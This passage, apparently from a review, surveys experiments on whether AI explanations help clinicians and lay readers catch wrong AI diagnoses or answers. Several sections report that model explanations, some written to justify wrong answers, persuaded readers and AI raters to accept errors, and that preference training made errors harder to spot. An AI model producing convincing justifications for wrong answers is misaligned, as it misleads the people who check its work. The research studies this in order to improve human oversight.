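The best result for detailed reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s picture quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from options. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with a chain-of-thought explanation.

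| What the AI showed | AI's own accuracy | Average length | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong AI diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 63 words | 5.0 points | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first entry) | 209 words | 2.5 points | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 189 words | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the first is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the second is for wrong diagnoses with an incorrect one. The chain-of-thought group also beat the bare-answer group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7. All three of its advantages were statistically significant. The other two groups did not clearly do better than radiologists without AI.

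Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the bare answer, so there is no sign that the reasoning exposed more mistakes than the bare answer did. It may have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, since they followed 91% to 94% of those with the reasoning and 81% to 90% with the bare answer.

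The groups also received different advice from the AI, because each format needed its own prompt and GPT-4's answers varied with the prompt. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with chain of thought and 15 with the bare answer. That one extra correct case could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, which would be most of the 7.2-point advantage.

The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did best with chain of thought. The researchers also compared the groups only on cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. Chain of thought had no significant advantage on those cases, where radiologists scored 94.0% with it, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare answer and 77.6% without AI. The percentages are consistent with a subset of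 eight cases. Since all three assisted groups scored so highly, the AI was presumably right in nearly all of the eight, leaving almost no mistakes to catch.

The list did badly mainly because its first entry was often wrong and radiologists adopted it anyway. In three cases the correct diagnosis was listed second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so readers stop considering others. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why radiologists also preferred a wrong first entry to a correct second one.

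### Why other experiments found harm

The radiology result seems to conflict with two other experiments. In the Wuhan experiment, explanations made students accept more wrong advice, and in the breast-imaging experiment, clinicians did worst with the fullest displays. Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. In Wuhan, explanations lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong but raised average accuracy, so a study that reported only the average would have found a benefit. The radiology experiment's main result is also an average, and with chain of thought the AI was right in four cases out of five, so the average could hide a similar drop on the cases it got wrong.

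The Wuhan researchers also gave both groups the same advice and varied only the explanation, so their experiment is better evidence of what an explanation does by itself. However, the participants were students.

Length does not explain the radiology result, because the list was slightly longer than the chain of thought but helped much less. Both were short, and the radiologists had no time limit. The experiment does not show how they would have handled several pages of raw reasoning.

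The type of case probably matters more. A chain of thought about a scan describes things that should be visible in the scan, so the radiologists could compare the two. In the Wuhan question about blood fats, the mistake was the choice of treatment goal, so there was nothing to look up. The extra details in the breast-imaging displays gave no reasons for the diagnosis, and the fixed order of the displays may also explain the breast-imaging result.

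Even the best group of radiologists scored lower than GPT-4 alone. In the terms introduced earlier, chain of thought produced augmentation but not synergy.

### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?*, the chest X-ray study mentioned earlier, compared written explanations with heat maps. Its 85 participants had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how accurate each explanation was, and the study gives a name to each combination of advice and explanation:

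| | More accurate explanation | Less accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | Convincing | Confusing |
| AI advice wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

A misleading explanation may, for example, correctly describe a shadow at the base of the lung and then attribute it to the wrong disease.

Across all cases, participants were about equally accurate with the four displays. Differences appeared when the researchers analyzed correct and incorrect advice separately. When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Misleading text made them about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.

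Text had the opposite effect in the confusing cases, where the AI was right but its reasons were poorly stated. Participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heat maps in these cases, because they accepted the advice despite its faults. Text therefore seems to have made people less inclined to object in general, more than it changed their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Objecting less raises accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong.

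Text combined with a heat map worked best in the convincing and revealing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. It beat advice alone by 6.3 points, text alone by 7.1 and heat maps alone by 4.5. A likely reason is that the text and the map can contradict each other. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung and the map highlights the right shoulder, a reader can see that something is wrong. The study did not test this mechanism, and the benefit disappeared in the misleading and confusing cases. Readers can't tell in advance which kind of case they have, so the combination helps only if the system's explanations tend to get worse when its answers do.

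The participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They liked text best and heat maps least, and thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both had the same accuracy. Decisions also took longer with richer displays, rising from 36.0 seconds with advice alone to 43.1 seconds with text and a heat map together.

### Trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighting

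Designers can also rearrange the reasons without adding any evidence. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four arrangements on 22 general practitioners, who diagnosed lung diseases from written records by choosing among three answers. Each doctor saw 40 cases, ten with each arrangement. The AI was less reliable in half of the cases.

| Format | Accuracy | Time per case | Workload score | Trust (out of 5) | Preferred by |
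|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93.0 s | 6.87 | 4.05 | 5 doctors |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 105.7 s | 8.35 | 3.53 | 2 doctors |
| Table | 96.8% | 88.2 s | 7.34 | 3.02 | 3 doctors |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 91.7 s | 7.92 | 4.17 | 8 doctors |

Workload, time and trust differed significantly between the formats, but accuracy did not. The experiment had little chance of detecting a difference in accuracy, because doctors made only about 6 wrong diagnoses in 220 decisions with the decision tree and 10 in 220 with the flowchart. They had up to 90 seconds with the patient's record before seeing the AI's answer, so many of them probably already knew the diagnosis. The results also combine cases the AI got right with cases it got wrong, so they do not show how often doctors caught the AI's errors with any format.

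When the AI was less reliable, doctors took 28 seconds longer with the decision tree (107.0 seconds instead of 79.0) but only 6 seconds longer with the table. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors took more time to verify doubtful advice. If so, the tree may have given them more to verify, since each branch shows a condition that the patient either meets or does not. Doctors might also just have been confused by a tree that led to the wrong conclusion.

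Doctors trusted highlighted text most and preferred it most often, but it was no more accurate than the other formats. They said they liked it because it was familiar and kept the full clinical context. Keeping the context matters for checking, because a reader who still has the original record can notice a fact that the AI missed.

### Comparison images for sonographers

Some systems explain an answer by showing similar examples. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images first without help, then with the AI's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of images from the AI's training data, so a reader could see that the fetus resembled, for example,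 one at 30 weeks.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second improvement could easily be due to chance. Results also varied widely between people, and some did worse with explanations than without. One participant agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it on every image in both stages, so the explanations cannot have helped them find any mistakes.

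Neither age, experience nor attitude to AI predicted who would benefit, but with ten participants, a search through many characteristics could easily have missed a real predictor. Those who later said the explanations had helped tended to be those whose estimates had improved. The clinicians relied on different features of the images, and a comparison is useful only to someone who knows which similarities matter.

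The task was unusual for the clinicians because sonographers normally calculate age from measurements rather than estimate it by eye. The AI's error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better, on average, to accept every estimate. Their confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but their trust in the AI did not. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants trusted the AI less after seeing that it judged images differently than they did.

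### Source passages and generated explanations

The clearest difference in missed errors comes from an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026). The participants were 162 members of the American public, so the results may not carry over to experts. They read answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found, which an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation but had no access to the article.

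Participants accepted 71.5% of the answers with the full article, 64.7% with the passages and 86.5% with the generated explanations. From these figures and the overall accuracy in each group, one can work out approximate detection and false alarm rates:

| What readers saw | Time per correct judgement | Error detection rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
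| Full article | 45.8 s | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Generated explanation | 25.4 s | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Readers of generated explanations missed about 60% of the errors, three times as many as readers of the passages. Sensitivity, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, was nearly the same in all three groups, so the main effect of the explanations was to make readers more likely to accept an answer. They also rarely rejected correct answers, so their overall accuracy was only slightly lower than that of full-article readers (80.8% compared with 85.7%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Readers were equally confident in all three groups.

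The instructions probably made the effect larger. The researchers had told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. But participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct, so they had good reason to treat a one-sided argument as a second opinion. An explanation that gave the evidence for and against the answer might have done less harm.

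The passages worked differently because nobody had written them to persuade. For example, one wrong answer for the study's location was Alberta, Canada, but the article gave the location as Scotland. A reader given three paragraphs about Scottish woodland can see the conflict without evaluating an argument. But when an answer summarized several parts of the article, three paragraphs might not contain all the evidence for it, and readers tended to reject it. Readers judged such answers most accurately with the full article. Its advantage over the generated explanations was statistically significant, but its advantage over the passages could be due to chance.

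### Layouts for written reasoning

When readers must check the reasoning itself, as in mathematics, researchers can plant an error in one step and see whether readers find it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used this method to test six layouts. GPT-5 wrote solutions to arithmetic, logic and general-knowledge problems in each layout. The 50 participants came from university classes and needed no expertise.

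| Layout | Preferred by | Faulty step found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common of several solutions | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Reusable template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Plain steps did best on both measures, while the layout that most people preferred was among the worst for finding the mistake. A plan such as "first find the total cost, then subtract the discount" adds text with no calculation to check, and it may distract the reader from the line where the arithmetic goes wrong.

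The table is based on few judgments, because each participant judged each layout only once in this part of the study, and some of the texts were correct and some faulty. The difference in false alarms between plain steps and the series of smaller problems probably reflects the answers of a few people. Plain steps and a plan differed much more in how often participants found the faulty step, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance. Lim and colleagues also planted errors in the general-knowledge problems for only two of the layouts, so the faults were not equally hard to find in all six.

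Other experiments have had better results with structured displays. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 participants each checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive versions of the same reasoning, shown as text, as simplified computer code, or as a graph with arrows connecting each result to the numbers it came from.

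| Format | Error detection rate | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 60 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

The interactive versions kept the problem and a summary of its numbers in a panel beside the reasoning, and gave each quantity its own color wherever it appeared. A reader could see, without scrolling back, that a 12 in the problem had become a 21 in the third step. Interactive text used much the same words as ordinary text, so its 7.1-point lead suggests that these aids help even without a diagram. The study cannot separate the effects of the panel, the colors and the buttons for moving through the steps.

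This helps explain why structure worked here but not in the six-layout experiment. Zhou and colleagues changed how existing steps were displayed and linked them to their inputs. Lim and colleagues compared different ways of solving the problem, each with its own text, some of which was only organizational. Neither study shows how well doctors would check a clinical argument, where the link between two findings is seldom arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also drew their problems from a pool of 450 faulty solutions and 50 correct ones, and people search harder when errors are that common.

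Software can also point readers to suspicious steps. ReasonDiag, the tool presented in *When the Chain Breaks*, splits a model's reasoning into sentences, picks out those that make checkable claims and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims on the web and translates inferences into formal logic so a program can test whether they follow. The reader sees possible errors in red, with lines linking each one to the later steps it affects. One mathematics student followed such a line back from a wrong answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing it by one.

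In a test on 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its warnings were right. At those rates, if 100 sentences contained 10 errors, it would flag about 26 sentences, 8 of which would contain errors. A reader who checked only the flagged sentences would have about a quarter as much to check but would miss at least 2 errors. Sixteen people from a university, in fields from finance to biochemistry, tried the tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. There was no comparison group working from plain text, so the ratings don't show that the tool helped anyone find more errors.

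### A measure of error verifiability

Researchers who want to improve explanations need to measure how well those explanations expose wrong answers. Readers' overall accuracy is a poor measure, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but catches no errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of error verifiability, the degree to which an explanation lets a reader judge correctly whether the answer is right.

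They first ask a rater, who can be a person or a language model, to judge the answer without its explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the rater accepted it. Raters then judge the answers with their explanations. If v₁ to v₄ are the shares of correct verdicts in the four groups, the score is:

v_bal = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)/4

Every group counts equally, however few answers it contains. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, because they are right about all the correct answers and mistaken about all the incorrect ones. A score of 1 means that readers of the explanations always judge the answers correctly.

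The next table shows how two models scored on school mathematics problems, with three language models as raters. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 77.9% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 95.9%.

| Model's answer | Verdict without the explanation | Correct verdicts with it: Llama 3.1 8B | Correct verdicts with it: DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 59.5% | 7.3% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 76.4% | 26.3% |
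| Right | Rejected | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| Right | Accepted | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| Score (v_bal) | | 0.80 | 0.57 |

When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, its explanation usually persuaded even the raters who had rejected the bare answer to accept it. Some of this reversal may have occurred because raters could reason in writing before judging a bare answer but not before judging an explained one. The model also got only about 8 of the 200 problems wrong, and these were probably the hardest to judge. Based on these figures, raters would accept fewer wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model, despite its low score. They would accept a wrong answer on about 3% to 4% of all problems with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 5% to 9% with Llama.

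Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, where higher accuracy usually came with lower verifiability. Training on human preferences also made some wrong answers harder to spot, which is consistent with the earlier study of RLHF.

A small test with people gives limited support for using AI raters. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a mathematics entry test judged answers to competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Their agreement with the AI raters was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI raters' scores are therefore a rough guide to how people would do, and nobody has calibrated them against doctors.

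Rewording explanations did little to make them easier to verify. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in formal language or more concisely. All three rewrites lowered the verifiability score on the school problems, and the effects elsewhere were mixed. The raters were AI models, which had no side panel or colors and no working memory to relieve, so the result for numbered steps may not contradict the benefit of interactive text. Hedged language also helped little. Models often fail to detect their own errors, so hedging only their least confident answers worked no better than hedging all of them.

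Two methods that brought in new information did raise the score. In the first, a model compared the explanation with other solutions to the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 in mathematics but did not reliably help with factual questions, probably because several solutions can repeat the same false claim. In the second, used for factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim separately and inserted a note after any it judged false or unverifiable. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. If the checker makes the same mistake as the original model, however, it adds no note, and the explanation may look safer than before.

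### Making an error quick to see

In the catheterization case, suppose again that the laboratory report contradicts the AI's eosinophil count. A decision tree with a branch for "raised eosinophils" would show the doctor that the diagnosis depends on the count, but neither the tree nor a more fluent explanation would show her that the count is false. She would see the error at once if the display put the original laboratory value, with its date, beside the sentence that cites it. The display should copy the value directly from the record, since a second AI summary could repeat the mistake.

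Putting the evidence next to each statement can make checks much faster, which lets a reader check more statements. In the earlier example, a doctor with 120 seconds for 24 statements had a 20% chance of catching a given error if each check took 20 seconds. If each check took 10 seconds, her chance would double to 40%. At 5 seconds, she could check every statement, and her chance would be 80%. These figures assume that faster checks are just as reliable. No experiment described here planted errors in medical explanations and varied only the position of the evidence, so the real gain is unknown.

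Checking an explanation against the patient's record can expose statements that the record contradicts. It helps less with a bad inference, and values that match the record may even make the doctor more confident in the conclusion. To check an inference, she needs to see which findings the diagnosis depends on and what would count against it. If the explanation states how soon injury from the injected dye normally appears and when the patient fell ill, she can test the argument against what she knows. A phrase such as "the overall picture is most consistent with" is too vague for her to test.

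Evidence shown beside each sentence of an explanation cannot reveal omissions. To help readers find them, a display could list the abnormal results missing from the explanation. For a patient with five diseases, that list might be long, and reading it would use some of the time saved by the rest of the display.

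## Whether judging first, training or feedback improves the check

A hospital can also leave the AI's explanation as it is and change how doctors check it. It can ask a doctor to record her own opinion before she sees the AI's, make her look up evidence, warn her about errors, train her to find them, or show her afterwards how her patients fared. Researchers have tested some of these measures, with mostly disappointing results.

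### The case for judging first

A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may look mainly for findings that fit it and never form an opinion that could conflict with it. If she writes down her own diagnosis first, she has something to compare with the AI's. This is a common form of cognitive forcing, a term for any design that makes people think before they can accept an AI answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

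When an expert disagrees with the AI, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Suppose a doctor classifies heart sounds as normal or abnormal, is right 80% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The table shows what she would see in 100 cases.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 22 | 3 |
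| 90% | 26 | 8 |
| 60% | 44 | 32 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 0% | 80 | 80 |

An expert should defer to an AI that is right 96% of the time, because she would be right in only 3 of their 22 disagreements. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, she should usually keep her own answer. Judging first could help her notice a drop from 96% to 60%, since she would disagree with the AI twice as often. But this helps only if she concludes that the AI has become worse, and she could just as easily blame herself.

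### Skin images and the order of advice

The largest recent experiment on the order of advice is the dermatology study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to Columbia University, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments. In one, 623 lay people decided whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In the other, 153 primary care physicians, averaging six years of experience, typed in up to three possible diagnoses for a range of skin diseases. Each participant judged 12 images, and the AI was right about 80% of the time.

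The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. All four displays showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. Three also included an explanation, which was a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short text by GPT-4V. A separate image model made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V had to give reasons for each one, whether it was right or wrong.

Lay people got 69.7% of the images right on their own and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

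| What the AI showed | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text had the largest effect in both directions, as it did among the students in Wuhan. Based on these figures, written explanations would help lay people more than predictions alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The texts rarely described absent features, but they often treated ambiguous ones as clear. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text described the mole's two halves as not matching.

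The physicians had a much harder task. Without AI, they ranked the correct diagnosis first for only 11.5% of the images, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points), though the difference could be due to chance. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures for the published version. With written explanations, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than without AI.

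Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any display. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors, but the study recorded diagnoses and did not ask anyone to identify errors. The physicians also had little accuracy to lose, because they got only 11.5% of images right. If the images the AI got wrong were about as hard as the rest, copying every wrong prediction would have lowered a physician's accuracy by only about 11 points.

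The physicians also made little use of correct advice. With the AI's help, they put the right diagnosis first for about 33% of the images, although copying the AI would have made them right on about 80%. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, so they often listed the AI's answer below their first choice. Their resistance to wrong predictions may therefore have come partly from a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first.

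To test the order of advice, Xu and colleagues had half of the participants judge each image alone and then again with the AI. The other half first judged each image with the AI's output on screen, then reconsidered their answers after the output disappeared, so both groups made two decisions per image.

Judging before seeing the AI made almost no difference to final accuracy. Lay people who judged first did 0.5 points better than those who saw the AI first, and physicians who judged first did 2 points worse (95% confidence interval from 9 points worse to 5 points better). Neither difference was statistically significant.

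The order seemed to matter more for deference. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Seeing the AI's output first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points on average. Among physicians, the rise was largest in the group given written explanations, at 19 points. The researchers call this "clear evidence" for letting the clinician judge first.

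After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, none of the effects of order on deference was statistically significant. The rise among physicians with written explanations shrank to about 12 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 29. Each combination of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so a gap of 19 points amounts to three or four people.

The measure also suits the physicians' task badly, because most physicians saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two such images wrong 78% of the time, and could then be wrongly counted as deferential. Xu and colleagues found that deferential participants had been less accurate without the AI, but this follows partly from the definition, because a more skilled person is more likely to get at least one of those images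 right.

### A failing AI for heart sounds

In their heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues tested whether judging first helps people notice that an AI system is getting worse. The participants were 18 final-year medical students and 30 practicing physicians, most of whom were still in specialist training. They classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, and the AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and then 0%. The researchers had told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

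Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the answer and could change their own. Average final accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first made no significant difference overall.

Without prompting, only 12.5% of participants (three in each group) reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% did. The share was slightly lower among those who had judged first (33.3%) than among those who had not (41.7%), although those who judged first had a record of their own answers to compare with the AI's.

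Physicians who judged first may have drawn the wrong conclusion from their disagreements with the AI. Their confidence before seeing its answer fell over the four blocks, but the accuracy of their first answers did not. The drop in confidence was significant by the third block, while the drop in trust in the AI was significant only in the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI. The published procedure includes no feedback on the correct answers, so participants had no independent way to find out whether they or the AI was right.

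In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% in the other group. All of the AI's answers in this block were wrong and there were only two options, so these figures are also the shares of wrong advice that participants rejected.

It is unclear why this happened. In that block, the researchers had combined the sound of one recording with the picture of another, as an extra sign that the system was broken. Participants who saw the AI's answer first may have taken the mismatch as a reason to distrust that answer. Those who judged first encountered the mismatch while forming their own opinion, and may have doubted that opinion instead. The AI also failed completely in that block, so the study cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the failure.

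The gap may also be partly due to chance. The published means and standard deviations give a gap of 12.5 points with a standard error of about 7, which is not statistically significant for that block alone, though the pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups. The result is good reason to doubt that judging first protects against a failing AI, but weak evidence that it does harm.

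### Why the two studies seem to conflict

The dermatology study and the heart-sound experiment largely agree on final accuracy, since neither found an overall benefit from judging first. They appear to conflict because the dermatology study's measure of deference seemed to favor judging first, but the differences on that measure were uncertain.

If judging first reduces deference, the form of the advice may explain why only one study shows signs of it. Among the physicians in the dermatology study, the order made almost no difference to deference when the AI gave a bare prediction (0.2 points after adjustment), and the estimated difference was largest for written explanations. The heart-sound AI gave only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", next to pictures of the sound. A written explanation can influence what a reader sees in an image, so looking at the image first may matter more when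 the advice includes one. The groups in the dermatology study are too small to confirm this.

The two AI systems also differed in reliability. The one for skin images was right about 80% of the time throughout, while the one for heart sounds was introduced as highly accurate but then failed more and more often. A doctor who believes the advertised accuracy has good reason to abandon her first answer when the AI disagrees, and asking her to judge first does not correct that belief.

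The difficulty of the task also matters, because judging first can protect a correct opinion only if the reader has one. Most of the physicians' unaided diagnoses of skin diseases were wrong, so many of the physicians had no correct answer to defend.

According to Zewe, it might work better if the user proposed a diagnosis first and the AI then suggested other conditions to consider. Neither study tested this. Although the AI would not give a verdict, its suggestions could still mislead. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses often adopted the first one when it was wrong.

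### Looking up evidence and thinking again

Judging first is more likely to expose wrong answers than wrong reasons. In the catheterization case, a doctor might write down "cholesterol embolization syndrome" and then see that the AI agrees. The agreement gives her no reason to check the eosinophil count and might make her less likely to check it.

To help her catch that error, the software could require her to open the laboratory report and enter the count before it displays the AI's explanation. She would then read the AI's sentence with the correct number in mind. None of the experiments described here has tested such a requirement in medicine. The closest evidence is from Irons and colleagues' experiment, in which readers with the source article caught far more wrong answers than readers of generated explanations. But it did not compare optional with compulsory reading.

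Requiring doctors to look something up works only if the requirement covers the right facts. If the software always asks for the same three laboratory values, the check will miss an error in a fourth, and doctors may learn to copy the values without thinking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a related danger called metacognitive offloading. A clinician who lets the AI gather and rank the facts may also stop judging whether its reasoning is adequate. A form that she can fill in mechanically does not prevent this.

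Another approach is to have the doctor reconsider her conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends structured checks for contradictions and a "diagnostic time-out" when the AI's output conflicts with what the doctor finds at the bedside. Both depend on her noticing a conflict or looking for one.

Trials of reflection in diagnosis without AI had mixed results. *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Mamede and colleagues, 2010) found that residents sometimes wrongly gave a patient a diagnosis they had recently encountered in a similar-looking case. Structured reflection, in which they listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, corrected some of these mistakes. General advice to be careful seems to help less. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*,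 Norman and colleagues (2014) told some residents to work quickly and others to be slow and thorough. The second group took longer but was no more accurate.

The dermatology study included a simple form of reflection with AI. Participants who had started with the AI's output looked at each image again once the output was gone. Lay people's accuracy rose by 0.2 points and physicians' by 2.3, and both changes could easily be due to chance. Participants had little reason to change their minds, because the second look came with no new evidence or specific question.

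### Feedback from patients' outcomes

Doctors might learn to recognize a faulty AI system if they saw what happened to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 self-reported physicians recruited online. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labeled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

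The labels were meaningless, and recovery did not depend on them. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues take the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

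| | High sensitivity | Low sensitivity | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | – |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | – |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed in them at the end. They also thought a useless drug had a substantial effect. In the first experiment, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability clearly influenced how often they treated patients.

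The physicians' own decisions partly explain why the feedback failed. In the first experiment, they gave an effective drug more often to patients labeled highly sensitive, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients with that label would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others. A physician who only counted recoveries would think the AI was right. To see that it was wrong, she had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

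Even that comparison would not have been conclusive in the first experiment. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups this small, recovery rates differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six, even when the drug works equally well in both. A physician with good reason to trust the AI could reasonably still have suspected a moderate difference in how well the drug worked.

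Small samples cannot explain the physicians' ratings of the useless drug. The average physician left about 26 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover. The physicians may have paid attention mainly to the patients they treated. Their ratings for the highly sensitive group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients in both experiments. Some may have reported that rate instead of comparing it with the rate among untreated patients.

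Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been following a sensible professional habit. Doctors learn to work within established classifications, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the AI. The feedback was not enough to correct the physicians' beliefs, but the experiments can't show whether it had any effect, because every group received it. They also can't show whether labels from an AI are especially hard to give up, because no group received labels from a human.

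Doctors would usually learn even less from real outcomes, because these arrive late and depend on many things besides the AI's advice. A patient can recover even after the wrong treatment, for example. Researchers who have planted the errors themselves could give more direct feedback by telling the doctor which of the statements she had just accepted were false. None of the experiments described here has tested whether this makes doctors better at checking AI explanations.

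### Warnings

A warning is the easiest form of training to give. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 616 participants in all. In the first, 175 university students played the role of clinicians and classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. They judged 60 samples with help from an AI that always erred in the same direction, for example by calling healthy samples diseased. They then judged 25 samples alone.

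In the first experiment, some students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read the error rate followed wrong advice less often and copied the AI's bias less. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be wrong or biased also reduced copying.

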